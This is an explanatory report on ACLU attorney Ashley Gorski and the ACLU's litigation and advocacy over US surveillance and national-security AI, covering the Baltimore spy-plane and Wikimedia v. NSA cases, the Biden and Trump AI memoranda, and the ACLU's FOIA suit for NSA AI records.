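# Ashley Gorski and the ACLU on AI in US National Security and Surveillance

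## Who Ashley Gorski is and what her surveillance cases were about

The National Security Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) litigates and lobbies on surveillance, watchlists, discrimination and other national-security issues. Its lawyers argue that US intelligence and defence agencies are adopting artificial intelligence under rules the agencies can waive for themselves, and so secretly that outsiders cannot tell what the tools do or whether any safeguards work. They also say the tools add to the government's existing legal power to search Americans' communications without a warrant.

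Ashley Gorski is one of those lawyers. According to her ACLU biography, she studied at Yale College and Harvard Law School, then clerked in New York for two federal judges, Jon O. Newman on the appeals court and Miriam Goldman Cedarbaum on the trial court. She also worked at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell before joining the ACLU in 2013. She was a senior staff attorney there for years and had become a senior counsel by mid-2026. Besides her surveillance work, she has represented Muslim Americans whom border officers questioned about their religion, Chinese immigrants challenging a Florida law that restricts who may buy a home, and Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly prosecuted.

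Two of her surveillance cases explain most of the Project's current concerns about AI, although neither was about AI. She worked on the briefs in both, and a colleague argued each appeal. The ACLU won one and lost the other.

### The planes over Baltimore

From May through October 2020, a contractor for the Baltimore police photographed the city from planes. The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather, the planes covered around 90% of the city for about twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, so faces weren't visible.

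Usually nobody watched the images live. After a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, the contractor's analysts went back through the images, found the dots at the scene and traced where each had come from, where each went next, whom they met, and where those people went. The contract also let the company combine the tracks with the police's street cameras, licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors. The company was to keep the images for 45 days.

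A group of community activists sued in April 2020, before the first flight. The ACLU and its Maryland affiliate brought the case for them, according to the ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*. A trial judge refused to stop the programme, and a panel of appeal judges agreed with him. All fifteen judges of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then reheard the case and ruled for the activists by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

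The case depended on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause. With some exceptions, police need a judge's warrant before they search, so the dispute is often about whether something counts as a "search". Courts usually decide this by asking whether the government has invaded an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

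Outdoor tracking is a hard case for that test, because anyone can see a person walking down a street. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a suspect's car. In 2012 five justices agreed that long-term GPS monitoring, which had lasted 28 days in that case, was different. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's past phone locations from the phone company, since a record of all someone's movements reveals things that no single trip does, such as whether they go to church every Sunday.

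Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, thought *Carpenter* settled the matter. The images recorded the daytime movements of everybody in Baltimore over at least the past 45 days, so police could trace where a suspect had been even if they hadn't suspected that person at the time. Gregory thought showing people as dots did little to keep them anonymous. Most people start and end the day at home, so police could link a dot to an address by seeing where it stopped for the night. He cited a study of about 1.5 million phone users in which four randomly chosen location points were enough to identify 95% of them. He concluded that opening the images was therefore a search, and that doing it without a warrant was unconstitutional.

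The trial judge had reasoned that the pictures revealed little by themselves, and that the activists were lumping the planes together with every other tool the police had. Gregory answered that the search happens when police access the data, and that a court must ask what the data can reveal once analysed, however much labour the analysis takes. This part of the ruling bears most obviously on AI, because if the hours analysts spent turning raw images into a finished track did not make the search lawful, having software do that work presumably would not either.

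Judge Wilkinson, who wrote the main dissent, thought the majority had the facts wrong. The trial judge had found that analysts could follow a person for twelve hours at most and lost anyone who walked into a building. Wilkinson saw this as the kind of short-term tracking the Supreme Court had always allowed, and the Court had also approved aerial photographs far sharper than these. He pointed to the 335 people murdered in Baltimore in 2020 and argued that the city's elected leaders deserved room to experiment. He also thought the appeal was moot because a new mayor had opposed the programme, the city had cancelled the contract, and the contractor had deleted all but 14.2% of the images. The majority replied that the police still had images and reports from about 200 cases and could open them at any time.

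The central question is whether analysts could find the same person again the next day, and the later evidence favours the majority. New York University's Policing Project, which the city had enlisted to audit the programme, described one report that followed a vehicle over three days and listed eleven places where it stopped. Gregory mentioned the audit but did not rely on it, because it was not in the trial record. Wilkinson had a stronger argument about procedure, because the majority ruled on a record of fewer than a hundred pages and on a request for a preliminary injunction, where plaintiffs have to show only that they are likely to win.

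The ruling also concerned a city police force whose methods were mostly public, so the Fourth Circuit judges could describe the cameras, the shifts and the contract in detail. Gorski's other case was against an agency that would not confirm where its equipment was.

### Wikimedia against the NSA

In 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and eight other organisations sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, over a programme called Upstream. Upstream operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and handling what it collects.

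The Fourth Circuit's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021) describes how Upstream works. The NSA picks a target and lists the target's "selectors", such as email addresses and phone numbers (keywords and names are not allowed). It sends these to the companies that run the internet's main cables, which must help intercept messages to or from those selectors. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a selector. The NSA gets most of its Section 702 internet communications directly from internet service providers, a method the lawsuit did not challenge.

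Nobody can sue in a federal court without standing, which requires a concrete injury. For secret surveillance this is a serious obstacle, since the people under surveillance do not know it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out an earlier challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government would intercept them. Wikimedia tried to get around this with an argument in three steps:

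1. Its communications travel over every cable that carries internet traffic into and out of the United States.
2. The NSA monitors at least one of those cables.
3. To find its targets' messages on that cable reliably, the NSA must be copying everything on it, Wikimedia's messages included.

The trial judge, T.S. Ellis, dismissed the suit in 2015. The appeals court revived Wikimedia's claim in 2017, but not those of the other eight plaintiffs, and Ellis dismissed it again in December 2019, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's chronology. By then the dispute had narrowed to the second and third steps, and engineers had become involved in arguments over the third.

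The government's expert, Henning Schulzrinne, had no access to classified information. He argued that the NSA could in theory program a router to filter traffic by internet address before copying any of it, and so avoid copying Wikimedia's traffic. Wikimedia's expert, Scott Bradner, conceded that this was possible but said it would mean deliberately ignoring most of the internet. He thought it more likely that the NSA copied the traffic first, perhaps with an optical splitter, and filtered it afterwards. An optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre-optic cable to produce an exact duplicate of the traffic.

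Wikimedia's best evidence was a sentence in a declassified 2011 opinion by the surveillance court. It recorded the government's concession that the NSA "will acquire" a domestic message mentioning a selector if the message crossed an international link that the agency was monitoring. Judge Albert Diaz, who wrote the lead opinion in Wikimedia's case, and Judge Diana Gribbon Motz read this as evidence that the NSA monitored such a link and copied everything on it. They thought this was enough to send the question of standing to a trial.

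But the trial never took place, because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, had claimed the privilege over seven categories of information, including where and how Upstream operates. Wikimedia asked the court to examine the secret material in private, under a procedure in the surveillance statute. Diaz and the third judge, Rushing, held that this procedure applies only when the government itself wants to use surveillance evidence against someone. Diaz then concluded that the government could not defend itself without revealing how Upstream works, and that a trial in which only one side could present evidence would be a mockery, so he ordered the case dismissed.

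Wikimedia lost two to one, but the two judges who ruled against it gave different reasons. Rushing thought the case should end because Wikimedia had not shown standing, and she did not join the part of Diaz's opinion that dismissed the suit because of state secrets. Two of the three judges thought Wikimedia had enough evidence of injury to go to trial, and only Diaz based the dismissal on secrecy.

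Motz objected that the government had offered only far-fetched hypotheticals, and that a judge could have tested them in private. If that was enough to win, she wondered "whether any electronic surveillance case could ever proceed to the merits". Diaz answered that the government offered hypotheticals because the truth was secret, and that in other surveillance cases it had not invoked the privilege or had invoked it narrowly. His first answer is fair to the government as a defendant, but it does little to address Motz's worry, because the better an agency keeps a programme's workings secret, the harder it is for anyone to challenge the programme in open court. The suit ended in 2023, according to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cases for Ashley Marie Gorski*, without a ruling on whether Upstream is constitutional.

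### How Americans' messages end up in the databases

Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, but when the NSA collects a target's messages, it also gets the target's correspondence with people in the United States. Gathering Americans' communications this way is called "incidental collection." The word "incidental" misleadingly suggests something small, since the government had more than 120,000 targets under Section 702 in 2017, according to a figure Wikimedia gave the Fourth Circuit.

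Once the messages are in a database, an analyst can search it for a particular American's communications. The government calls this a US-person query. Critics call it a backdoor search because the analyst can read, without a warrant, messages that the government would have needed a warrant to collect directly. The same problem arises with collection under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most US intelligence collection abroad. No court approves what agencies gather under it.

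Gorski wrote about these powers for the general public well before the current wave of AI. The ACLU lists posts by her from 2017 to 2021, most of them on NSA spying and the secrecy around it. One from February 2020 is titled *The Government is Using its Foreign Intelligence Spying Powers for Routine Domestic Investigations*. In two more from that year, she attacks government plans for face recognition at airports, the subject on the list closest to AI. She has also given expert testimony on US surveillance law in international forums.

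### Who speaks for the Project on AI

Most of the Project's public advocacy on AI, however, comes from Gorski's colleagues. Patrick Toomey, its deputy director, who argued the Wikimedia appeal, told a Senate forum in December 2023 that he leads the ACLU's work on AI and national security. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) objected to a two-tier approach that would set firm AI safeguards for most federal agencies but not for national security systems. These are government information systems used for intelligence, military or related work, and they are exempt from general federal AI rules. Toomey wanted the same baseline safeguards for both, with exceptions only for specific uses where security strictly required them.

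When President Biden issued separate rules for those systems in October 2024, Toomey again responded for the Project. He said in a statement that the policy "does not go nearly far enough", as quoted in ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*.

Shaiba Rather, then a fellow at the Project, requested the documents on 7 March 2024 from the NSA, the Defense Department's inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. She used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. Her letter, the ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act Concerning the National Security Agency's Use* (2024), connects AI to the older surveillance disputes. Rather wrote that the NSA may use AI to choose new surveillance targets, to process intercepted calls and text, and to analyse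 the mass of communications it collects, which often includes those of people in the United States. The agency had published too little for her to say definitely how it used AI. The ACLU (2024) sued for the records on 25 April. Rather and Toomey, not Gorski, signed the ACLU's post about the NSA's use of AI.

Gorski did co-write a later opinion article with Toomey, which called on Congress to act. The Guardian published it on 9 March 2026 as *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (Gorski and Toomey, 2026).

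## The rules for national-security AI and the ACLU's objections to them

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises federal agencies for the president. In March 2024, its director, Shalanda Young, set safeguards for the government's own AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10. It required agencies to assess and test an AI system before using it in ways that could significantly affect people's rights or safety.

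M-24-10 did not cover national security systems and largely exempted the intelligence agencies. OMB (2024) explained that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had reserved those systems for a separate memorandum. It added that agencies could not freely apply the national security label, because federal law limits which systems qualify. Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the ACLU, called M-24-10 "an important step, but only a step". The ACLU complained that the exempt agencies were racing to use AI in deciding whom to surveil, put on watchlists or target with lethal weapons.

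Patrick Toomey anticipated the exemption in his Senate statement of December 2023. He described the Automated Targeting System, which the Department of Homeland Security uses to judge whether travellers pose a threat. It relies on secret rules, and its results can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches and unexplained visa refusals. The department had published no data on the system's reliability. Toomey wanted the president to extend OMB's draft rules to the national security agencies, with any exceptions made public. Later that month, he and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, repeated the proposal in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, published by Just Security. They also asked Congress for an independent oversight body, modelled on the board that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

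### A watchlist tool under the 2024 framework

Biden issued the separate memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (the 2024 memorandum), on 24 October 2024. Much of it covers subjects other than safeguards, such as computing power and visas for skilled engineers. The detailed safeguards are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) (the 2024 framework).

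To see how the framework worked, suppose an intelligence agency wanted software that reads travel records, social media posts and intercepted messages, and scores each person from 0 to 100 as a possible terrorist. Analysts would review the people with high scores and decide whom to propose for a watchlist.

The agency would start with the list of nine prohibited uses, which no official could waive (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Under two of these prohibitions, agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of profiling people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, or of unlawfully disadvantaging them because of their religion, ethnicity or similar traits. Software that raised a score only because someone had joined a protest would break the first rule. If it weighed the protest together with a trip abroad, the agency could argue that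 it had not relied solely on the protest. If the software gave Muslims higher scores without anyone intending it, neither prohibition would clearly apply, although the agency would have to deal with the bias at a later stage.

Next the agency would decide whether the tool was "high-impact". The framework presumed that an AI tool was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" whether officials class someone as a known or suspected terrorist, and if that label could affect the person's liberty, job, immigration status or entry to the country. The watchlist tool would seem to qualify easily. But the agency would make this decision itself, and it might argue that analysts used the score only to decide whose file to open first.

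An agency had to follow twelve minimum practices for a high-impact tool. It had to show in writing that the tool suited the task better than the alternatives, and it could not use the tool unless the benefits "meaningfully" outweighed the remaining risks. It had to check the quality of the data, test the tool in realistic conditions and look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It had to train analysts, including to avoid trusting a computer's output automatically, and make specific people accountable for the decisions. "To the extent practicable", someone who hadn't worked on the tool had to evaluate it. The agency had to keep monitoring the tool for as long as it was in use.

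A waiver could remove any of these requirements. The agency's Chief AI Officer could grant one for up to a year, and renew it, after consulting the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers "or other relevant agency officials". The officer had to find in writing that following the safeguard would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical agency operations;
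- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The second ground is the loosest. For example, if the agency had no good way to test the software on messages in Somali and wanted it running before a major summit, the officer could waive the test and renew the waiver a year later. But the officer had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days and could not delegate the decision.

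The agency would also list the tool and its risks in a yearly inventory for the national security adviser. The public would learn much less, and nobody had to tell the people on the watchlist that software had scored them. Departments had to publish the number of waivers they had granted, the number that were active, and any categories they had added to the prohibited and high-impact lists. Their oversight officials had to write annual reports and release as much of them as secrecy allowed.

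### Testing the ACLU's objections

On the day the rules came out, the ACLU objected that they let agencies "police themselves", as ABC News reported. The Chief AI Officer's job description is the best evidence for this. The framework allowed this officer to carry out the independent evaluation. The officer also chaired the board that received the evaluation, or chose its chair, and could waive the evaluation. The officer was also supposed to promote AI inside the agency and remove barriers to its use. A conscientious officer might manage all this well, but the framework didn't require anyone outside the agency to check the officer's work.

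Toomey made the fuller case in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions. He pointed out that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the counterterrorism watchdog he and Patel had proposed as a model. The Board would still have learned of waivers indirectly, because the framework required privacy and civil liberties officers to describe each one, with its justification, in the annual reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to Congress and the Board. Patel called this requirement potentially important but said such reports had often been "sanitized" in the past. Congress and the Board would also have received the reports only after the agency had made its decisions, and the framework gave them no power to reverse those decisions.

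The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. If the intelligence agencies published only the total number of active waivers, outsiders couldn't tell whether one of them covered the watchlist tool, or which safeguard it removed. Patel raised the more basic problem that outsiders didn't know which programmes came under the framework and which under M-24-10, and so couldn't tell which rules an agency was supposed to follow. The agencies' record gave little reason to expect them to disclose more than the minimum, since the NSA had finished AI studies and roadmaps without releasing any of them, according to the ACLU of Florida.

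Toomey's last complaint was that the memorandum did not address notice or redress, so people harmed by an AI system might never learn of it or get the mistake corrected. The framework did list procedures to "redress complaints" among the tasks that oversight officials "should" consider. But a traveller who doesn't know that software scored her would not know to complain about it, and a footnote ruled out any right that she could enforce in court.

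One defence of withholding notice is that an agency can't warn a suspected terrorist that it suspects him. Toomey accepted that the timing and content of notice may depend on the context, but he denied that the duty disappears entirely. The framework's rules for government staff partly support him. When AI contributed to an adverse decision about an employee, including one about access to classified information, the agency had to tell the employee, as far as the law allowed, and provide a way to appeal where practicable. So the drafters thought notice could work inside a secret agency. The comparison is imperfect, because an employee already knows that the agency is assessing her and a terrorist suspect may not. But it suggests that the agencies could have given notice in some cases, such as to someone whose visa they had already refused.

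The ACLU was less convincing when it said in its press release, which Liang quotes, that the policy "imposes few substantive safeguards". The policy had twelve mandatory practices, two of which barred the agency from using a tool that failed. Patel thought the practices broadly resembled OMB's rules, with a welcome addition on data quality. Biden had given the ACLU a good part of what Toomey asked for in 2023, but not the parts that would let outsiders see whether agencies were complying, such as the public inventories in OMB's draft.

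### The case for Biden's rules

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the safeguards as a way to speed up the use of AI. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said in the speech introducing the memorandum, which Liang quotes. He meant that officials who don't know what they may do with a new tool will put off using it, while clear limits let them go ahead. He also wanted the United States to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals. This is a reason to have clear rules, but not a basis for deciding how strict they should be or who should check them. The rules would have been just as clear with a public inventory of the less sensitive systems.

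Several experts in Just Security's collection still gave the administration credit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than the law required. He noted that the blueprint had contained a national security exception. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, praised the attention to legality and testing, though she wanted the agencies to justify themselves to someone less involved in the work, such as Congress. Patel praised the administration for addressing a subject that the European Union's AI Act had left out.

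Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that the rules might be too strict, the opposite of the ACLU's concern. He argued that China would not follow American limits, so the government should keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses in case they ruled out something useful. The framework allowed for this, since a committee of senior national security officials could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them, without going back to the president. Venkatasubramanian considered this flexibility a strength because it let the rules keep up with the technology.

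Patel ended her contribution by saying that nobody knew whether the rules would outlast the coming change of president.

### What Trump replaced

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). But the 2024 memorandum formally stayed in place. Agencies had 180 days from its release to start applying the framework's minimum practices, so the deadline fell in April 2025, after the Trump administration had rejected the thinking behind them.

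That same month OMB replaced M-24-10 with new guidance, M-25-21, for systems outside national security. The ACLU reacted fairly warmly. Venzke welcomed the recognition that AI has to work for the public, and the ACLU noted that agencies still had to test systems in advance, assess their impact, keep humans involved and offer people remedies and appeals. But OMB had dropped the express requirement to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, one of the protections Toomey had found lacking in the national security rules.

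On 5 June 2026, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) (the 2026 memorandum), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and "associated guidance". The 2026 memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly refers to it, because Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out the 2024 memorandum.

Under the 2026 memorandum alone, the agency with the watchlist tool would have far less to do. The document contains no high-impact category, no required check for bias and no inventory. Its waivers serve a different purpose. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and a waiver lets an agency keep such a supplier for up to a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened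 agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors. The text of the White House's 2024 memorandum doesn't support the second charge, since it told officials to simplify purchasing so that more companies could compete and the government could use a wide range of systems.

Some protections remain. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and their heads are responsible for seeing that they don't. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and intelligence and defence officials, including the NSA's director, must draw up standard methods for testing them. These protections could be useful, especially the testing. But the ban on unlawful surveillance does little to address the ACLU's main complaint, which is about surveillance that the government considers lawful, such as searching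 Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant.

The most important provision may be the one that gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a new policy on how agencies govern AI in these systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the structure of this interagency committee, mainly for cybersecurity. The new policy should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate", which is close to what Toomey asked for in 2023. If officials took that requirement seriously, people on a watchlist might gain the remedies and appeals that the 2024 framework never guaranteed. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no such policy appears to have become public by early December. Until one does, outsiders can't tell which of the old safeguards, if any, agencies still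 have to follow.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) concluded within days that the new memorandum had removed guardrails on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as paying "lip service" to civil liberties while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. EPIC also objected that it refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. The same passage does require agencies to respect the Constitution without limiting this to citizens. But the careless phrase could still matter, because immigrants are among the people most likely to end up in a tool like the Automated Targeting System.

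Others read the memorandum more favourably. Giovanni Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, and Klare saw it as more cautious than Trump's earlier AI policy. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen gave the fullest defence of the memorandum, arguing that the government now depends on AI it didn't build and needs its own ways to test it. He thought the memorandum treated both speed and safeguards as requirements. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" between the two presidents' policies, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

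Horowitz was thinking mostly about the military, where both presidents put human commanders in charge. EPIC's reading is closer to the text for someone on a watchlist, because the framework contained the assessments, bias checks and limits on waivers, and Trump withdrew it before any replacement was public.

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic had left open who decides what counts as unlawful surveillance, and Nguyen said that the authority to set the limits belonged with Congress rather than the president. The ACLU had wanted legislation for years, and a president could not rescind a statute as Trump rescinded the 2024 framework. The group does not appear to have issued a statement on the 2026 memorandum, and Gorski does not appear to have commented publicly on either president's memorandum. Her closest public comment is a Guardian article with Toomey, published three months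 before Trump signed his memorandum. It asked Congress for "basic guardrails" on the government's use of new AI tools, to protect people from warrantless invasions of privacy and from uses that threaten free speech.

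## The lawsuit for the NSA's records on AI

The ACLU began asking for the government's AI records three years before it sued. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, urged the intelligence agencies to build AI into every stage of their work by 2025. Later that month the ACLU sent a broad FOIA request to several agencies, including Homeland Security, the NSA and the CIA, according to Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI*. Toomey explained in a post that the ACLU wanted to know what kinds of AI tools the agencies were deploying, what rules constrained them, and what dangers they posed to equality, due process, privacy and free expression. He thought the commission had made useful recommendations, such as independent testing, but had put fast deployment ahead of strong safeguards.

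It isn't clear what the agencies released in response. Shaiba Rather's March 2024 request doesn't cite any records from 2021. Her account of the NSA's AI relies mostly on the commission's report, interviews with officials and press coverage.

### The documents officials had already praised

The 2024 request was much narrower. In the ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024), Rather named particular documents, most of which NSA officials had discussed publicly. George Barnes, then the deputy director, had described an "AI roadmap" in July 2023. That September the director, General Paul Nakasone, said the agency had recently finished a strategic study on using AI and machine learning, as reported in Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023). He also mentioned a five-year plan and a 60-day study of how generative AI would affect the agency.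 Congress had also ordered a roadmap for using AI in cyber operations, which had to identify the AI systems already in use. Some of these may be the same document under different names. The request covered all of them, along with any other plans, studies or inventories on the NSA's use of AI since the start of 2023.

Her other two requests were more likely to turn up problems. One was for every assessment since the start of 2022 of how the NSA's AI might affect privacy, civil liberties or civil rights. The other was for a report by two inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside an agency. The Department of Defense's inspector general had started the evaluation alone in August 2020, then ended it and began again jointly with the NSA's inspector general. The two offices finished in October 2022 and classified the report.

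Rather asked the agencies to hurry because the White House was drafting the 2024 memorandum, then due by July, and the public couldn't contribute much to rules for tools it knew nothing about. She also asked them to justify anything they withheld by citing a specific exemption, and to release the parts of each record that weren't secret. She requested the date and number of any classified document so that the ACLU could ask for a separate declassification review.

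### From the request to the complaint

An agency normally has twenty working days to respond to a FOIA request, and ten more in "unusual circumstances". The three offices quickly acknowledged the request but sent no records. The NSA refused to expedite it, and on 12 April rejected the ACLU's appeal. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also refused, and hadn't decided the ACLU's appeal when the suit began. The Defense Department's inspector general put the request in its expedited queue but warned that it might still miss the deadline.

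If an agency misses the deadline, the requester may go straight to court, though the agency doesn't automatically have to release anything. The ACLU sued on 25 April 2024 in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:24-cv-03147). In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the ACLU asks the judge to order the agencies to search thoroughly for the records and to process and release them immediately. It also asks the judge to stop the agencies from charging fees and to make them pay its legal costs.

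Gorski is not counsel on the complaint. The signature block lists Toomey and Rather for the ACLU, and Beth Haroules and Terry Ding for its New York affiliate.

The lawyers toned down one claim between the request and the complaint. In March, Rather had written that the government "is using" AI to help determine whom it surveils and puts on watchlists. In the complaint, they wrote that the government is "seeking to use" AI for those purposes, and that deployment "appears to be well underway" in many of these areas. The later wording is safer because the public evidence was mostly about other uses. NSA officials had described software that identifies speakers, processes human language and monitors American networks for attacks, but they had not said that software chose the agency's targets.

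Rather and Toomey were less careful in the post they published the same day. They wrote that the NSA "integrates AI into some of its most profound decisions", but they had just listed the agency's known uses of AI, such as monitoring its own analysts as they work, and said little else was known. Their description of the possible harm is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on AI making the final decision. A flawed tool could produce a bad tip, the NSA could pass it to the FBI or Homeland Security, and someone could face a wrongful arrest or trouble with their immigration status.

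The NSA didn't immediately respond when FedScoop asked about the suit for *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. Toomey told FedScoop he hoped the coming memorandum would include the transparency principles the intelligence agencies had already endorsed. In the end, the 2024 framework required departments to publish counts of their waivers, but not a list of their AI systems.

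### How a FOIA suit works

A FOIA suit avoids two of the obstacles that Wikimedia faced. The ACLU doesn't have to show that the NSA intercepted anyone's messages, because being refused records is itself an injury that lets a requester sue. And FOIA expressly allows the judge to read the disputed documents in private, which the Fourth Circuit would not do for Wikimedia.

These suits are usually slow, and few reach trial. The agency searches its files and reports how many pages it has found. The two sides then negotiate which records matter most and how many pages the agency will process each month, and update the judge in joint status reports. Officials go through the pages, black out what they consider exempt and release the rest. If the requester objects, the agency has to defend its redactions in sworn statements, often with an index of what it withheld. The judge then decides whether the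 exemptions apply. The agency bears the burden of proof, but judges give its statements a lot of weight when national security is involved.

Three of FOIA's nine exemptions are most likely to matter here:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 5 covers some internal advice and drafts, which could include parts of a roadmap that recommend what the agency should do next.

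Exemption 3 is especially powerful for the NSA because the National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires the agency to disclose its functions or information about its activities. To rely on that act, the NSA only has to show that the information concerns its activities, which would be true of almost any study of how it uses AI. It doesn't have to prove that a document is classified or that releasing it would do harm.

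The agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in a secret operation in the 1970s. The NSA gave this response to another requester, Jordan Lassiter, who had asked for all its records on using AI for algorithms and searching. In correspondence published as *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, Lassiter objected that the response was too broad. In *Wilner v. National Security Agency* (2009), the federal appeals court that covers New York accepted the NSA's Glomar response to lawyers for Guantánamo detainees who had asked whether the agency had intercepted their communications.

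The NSA would struggle to give the ACLU the same answer about the roadmap and the studies, because its director had said they existed. But that doesn't require the NSA to release them. Courts generally hold that officials give up secrecy only over the specific facts they have made public, and Nakasone had revealed little beyond the documents' existence and subject. The ACLU's complaint that officials boasted about studies they wouldn't publish is a good political argument, but in court it probably only helps show that the documents exist.

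### The case for secrecy

The government has a serious reason to withhold some of this material. If an agency's targets know what it can detect, they can work out how to avoid detection. Suppose one of the studies reported that the NSA's voice-recognition software was reliable on long calls in Arabic but often failed on calls under twenty seconds. Anyone who feared surveillance could then keep calls short. A list of the languages the software handles badly would be just as useful to them.

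This is awkward for the ACLU, because error rates are among the things it most wants to know. Rather and Toomey warn that AI systems may make more mistakes about people of colour, and outsiders can't check this without accuracy figures for each group. A foreign intelligence service could use the same figures to learn whom the software tends to miss.

The argument is weaker for records about rules. A target gains little from knowing who must approve a new tool, whether anyone tests it for bias, or whether analysts may act on its output without checking it. FOIA requires agencies to release any parts of a document they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, so the NSA could publish a testing requirement and black out the test results. Agencies often reply that adversaries can piece together small disclosures, and judges have often accepted this. That risk would justify some caution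 about technical details, but it is hard to see how it could justify withholding every page of a civil liberties assessment.

Judges do sometimes question an agency's reasons for withholding records. In another case about military AI, a journalist sued the Defense Department, which was withholding 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. A federal judge in Washington found that the department hadn't adequately explained why the exemption applied, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge denied both sides' requests for judgment without ordering the release of the pages, and left both sides free to try again.

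### What has happened since

The outcome of the ACLU's suit is unclear from public sources. Justia's *Second Circuit Other Statutes Cases*, a listing of court filings, shows that the judge has issued at least one decision or order, but not what the judge decided. In May 2025 the ACLU's case page, last updated a year earlier, still described the suit as ongoing and mentioned no released records. By then Biden had issued the memorandum that the ACLU had hoped the records would inform.

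The latest news report that may concern the case, Mealey's *Parties* (2025), came out in June and covers two suits, in separate courts, over the use of AI by the Defense Department and the NSA. The parties had told the judges that they were still negotiating over the requests or that the agencies were already producing records. The opening of the report doesn't name the suits. One is probably the ACLU's, but even then it would be unclear whether the ACLU was receiving documents or still arguing over which ones to process. No settlement, released records or ruling on the exemptions appears to have become public since.

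It wouldn't be unusual for the suit to end in a settlement. In an earlier FOIA suit by the ACLU against the NSA and other agencies, the government finished handing over documents in September 2017 and settled that December, agreeing to pay $35,000 (Liu, 2019, *ACLU v. NSA*). Another ACLU suit against the NSA ended in a settlement on 15 April 2024, ten days before the AI complaint (Haska and Molina, 2024). A settlement can get the ACLU useful records without a judge deciding whether the NSA was right to withhold the rest.

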